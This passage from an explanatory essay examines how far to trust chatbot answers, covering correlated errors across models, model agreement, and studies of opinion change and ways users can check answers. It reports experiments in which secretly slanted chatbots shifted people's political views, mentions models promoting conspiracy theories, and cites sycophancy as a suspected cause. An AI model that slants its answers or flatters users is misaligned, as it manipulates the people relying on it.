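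$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine models of the same quality would have reached 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected with independent errors. Rewording the instructions made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors.

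When all nine models gave the same answer, they were still right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when at least one disagreed. This is the opposite of what happened with the lone dissenter in the five-model example, which assumed that all questions were equally hard, whereas real models tend to split on the harder ones. Unanimity is therefore a good sign, but a much weaker one than agreement among nine independent opinions, which would almost never all be wrong.

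Kohli also estimated that panels of people would be worth four to six independent votes on these tasks. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check, because every answer comes from the same corpus and training. Repetition reduces the effect of chance variation between answers but does not reduce their shared bias. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the work of 53 graduate students who asked models hard science questions, repeating each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

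Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and converted the answers into lists of numbers to compare them. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

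Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Even answers that expressed different ideas passed the 80% similarity mark in 20–32% of cases. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected passed it two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Someone who asked five chatbots for ideas might mistake the river metaphor for a popular choice.

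### When a user disagrees with a chatbot

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that users should treat an AI's answer as one reason among others, even when the AI is more reliable than they are. It rejects the view that users in this position do best to adopt the AI's answer and ignore their own reasons. The usual argument for that view is that people who mix in their own less reliable judgment will be wrong more often.

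A simple case supports Lange. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, a user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the user should side with the model, so the user's own judgment never changes which answer they choose, but it should change how sure they are. The model is right 95% of the time when they agree and only 79% of the time when they disagree. A user who ignored their own view would be 90% sure in both cases, and wouldn't know which answers to look into further.

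Lange thinks people should normally defer to a reliable AI system unless the question is outside the area in which it has been validated, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or they have evidence that it probably didn't consider. A patient who has just come home from a clinic has evidence of this last kind. If a system's answers in one language are slanted towards a government, that bias is a reason not to defer to it, but only on questions about that government.

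Because language models share so many errors, a second chatbot's agreement should reassure a user less than its disagreement should worry them. Comparing the two chatbots' stated probabilities also can't settle what to believe in the way Aumann's theorem suggests, because the user can't tell from those figures whether both models read the same web page.

### What the answer leaves out

A chatbot's silence about a scandal at a clinic is strong evidence that there was none only if the chatbot would probably have mentioned one. Suppose it would mention a real scandal 90% of the time and never invents one. Its silence is then ten times as probable if there was no scandal. If censors or copyright rules kept most reports out of the training corpus, and the chatbot would mention a real scandal 20% of the time, its silence is only 1.25 times as probable if there was no scandal. Silence is even weaker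 evidence about subjects that post-training has taught the chatbot to avoid, or about events after its knowledge cutoff if it can't search for newer reports.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne raised a broader worry in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015). Milburn's *Unpossessed Evidence* (2023) explains it with Ballantyne's example of Sammy, who has read a dozen articles and a couple of books about free will and believes it is compatible with determinism. In a library she notices dozens more books on the subject, some of which argue against her view. The worry is whether she can reasonably go on believing it.

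Ballantyne argues that people have reason to doubt that their evidence is a fair sample. He defines a fair sample as one drawn so that every possible sample of that size was equally likely. By this standard, hardly anyone has fair evidence about anything, and neither does a language model.

Milburn thinks Ballantyne's arguments don't make such beliefs irrational. One argument relies on the fact that some body of evidence would count against the belief, but this is true of almost any disputed claim, so it is very weak evidence against the belief. Milburn also points out that people should adjust only once for the evidence they lack, because they would soon have no confidence left if they lowered it every time they remembered that evidence.

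If Sammy can't tell which view the unread books support, they give her a reason to be less sure of her own view but not to move towards the other one. Anna's case was different because she knew that all the missing clinic reports were bad. Milburn thinks the problem is more serious when the missing evidence is respectable. In the paper's opening example, a 16-year-old becomes convinced of behaviourism after reading B. F. Skinner, then hears that Noam Chomsky's criticisms have persuaded some scientists. She doesn't know what the criticisms are, but she knows that competent people take them seriously.

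A chatbot can help Sammy by summarizing the arguments in the books she hasn't read. But she would be relying on its choice of which arguments to include, and a fluent summary could make her feel well informed, as Gehlbach's readers did after seeing only half of an article.

Some people also have a duty to look further. *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) argues that evidence a person should have had can make their belief unjustified. A doctor who prescribes a drug on a chatbot's word without reading the safety notice is in a worse position than a patient who believes the same answer. Philosophers disagree about how widely this applies. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg argues that some well-known examples show only that missing evidence can prevent knowledge, not that it makes a belief unjustified.

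### What slanted models do to people's opinions

Experiments suggest that many listeners fail to discount a slanted answer. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor and divided spare money between four services before and after the conversation. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, among participants whose chatbot had the opposite political slant to their own.

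| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved towards the model's side, and people who already shared that side moved further towards it. In another task, people gave their opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Their opinions again mostly moved towards the model's. The exceptions were people who already agreed with the model, and liberal topics on which the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

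The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one. They differed mainly in which aspects of the issues they emphasised. This is closer to choosing evidence than to arguing more forcefully.

About two-thirds of the participants who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but this didn't significantly reduce its influence on them. A larger experiment might have found that recognising the bias gave some protection. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their views less on some questions, though the evidence for this was weak. People can also notice a bias without knowing how far to correct for it.

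A warning beforehand had a clearer effect in a later experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

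| | No warning | Strongest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (scale of 0 to 4) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Share who reversed their view completely | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. People who received it wrote more and argued more, so they weren't simply losing interest. But the chatbot was defending the expert consensus, so the warning made people less likely to accept that consensus. A general distrust of AI makes people discount accurate answers as well as slanted ones, so it can leave them no better informed. To discount only the slanted answers, they would need to know which subjects the slant affects.

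### The case for trusting them

The results for people who received no warning are also evidence for trust. A third of them gave up a mistaken belief about economics after three exchanges with a chatbot. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Some might also have answered differently the second time even without the conversation, because the researchers chose people who had just expressed a mistaken view. But the warnings changed the result, so the conversation must have had some effect.

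DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But they cite later work in which language models successfully promoted conspiracy theories. So when people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, that doesn't show that it told them the truth.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard that doesn't require anyone to decide which political opinions are correct. In these polls, researchers ask randomly chosen citizens for their opinions before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, most of them about proposals from four earlier polls. For each of 65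 proposals, they compared the shift in average opinion after the chats with the shift in the polls.

Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel showed no such pattern. This suggests that the chatbots presented many of the considerations that come up in a careful discussion. The evidence is only moderately strong, because 34 of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves, and the models' training text may have included accounts of the polls.

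The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the chatbots didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason. The six models had almost identical effects on opinion, although people found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. That should reassure anyone worried that one company's chatbot will pull its users in an unusual direction, but if the six share a slant, people won't escape it by switching between them.

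Another reason to trust a model is the breadth of its training data. A person who wants to know whether a drug interacts with grapefruit may find one article, while a model may have learned from hundreds, along with the studies behind them. Selection does little harm on questions like this, where nobody has much reason to hide the answer and many people have checked it. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and others, which found that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. A biased chatbot can still be useful if it is no worse than what its user would otherwise have read.

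### Which checks are worth making

An easy first check on an AI's answer is to ask again in a new conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then repeated the questions. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side, but 10.8% after doing its own research.

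A model that has spent an hour discussing a user's theory may therefore answer differently from one that has just started. Starting a new conversation removes this influence if the chatbot has no memory of earlier ones, but it doesn't remove a slant that the model learned in training, as Ding's results show.

Asking in another language can reveal some of that slant, because models often describe a government more favourably in the language of a country with little press freedom. If the two answers conflict, at least one is misleading or incomplete, but the user learns less from matching answers because both come from the same model. Small changes in wording can also alter an answer, so it is best to ask several times in each language. There seems to be no experiment on whether this makes people's beliefs more accurate, and there is little reason to expect it to help with questions about chemistry,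 for example.

Asking for the strongest evidence against an answer has better support from research on people. In Brenner's experiment, a single question about the missing side removed most of the gap between the two groups' predictions. But a chatbot can produce five objections to almost any claim, including that the Earth is round, so its objections count as evidence against an answer only if they are stronger than one would expect if the answer were true.

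Consulting primary sources is the most reliable of these checks, because it brings in evidence that didn't pass through the model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise recommends using better models or grounding answers in source documents rather than polling more models. Checking claims at random is better than checking only the surprising ones. Ten correct claims out of ten are encouraging, but a model that gets a quarter of its claims wrong would pass that test about one time in 18.

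Checking each claim also can't reveal what the model left out. Anna's reports would all have passed such a check, because they were all true. A user can test whether a chatbot has chosen its examples fairly by comparing them with a source that covers every case, such as official statistics, a full set of trial results or a court's list of decisions.

If developers disclosed their training corpora, outsiders could estimate what a model is likely to have missed. Researchers have already measured partisan text and state news in open corpora, but they can't do this directly for commercial models. Few users would read a description of trillions of words, though, and Enke's results suggest that many who did would still not correct for what was missing.

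Users would probably learn more from test results on questions with known answers, broken down by subject and language. A single accuracy score could hide a slant like the one in the clinic example, so the results should also show which way the errors go. A user who knows how often a model praises bad clinics can judge how much weight to give its praise without seeing the corpus.
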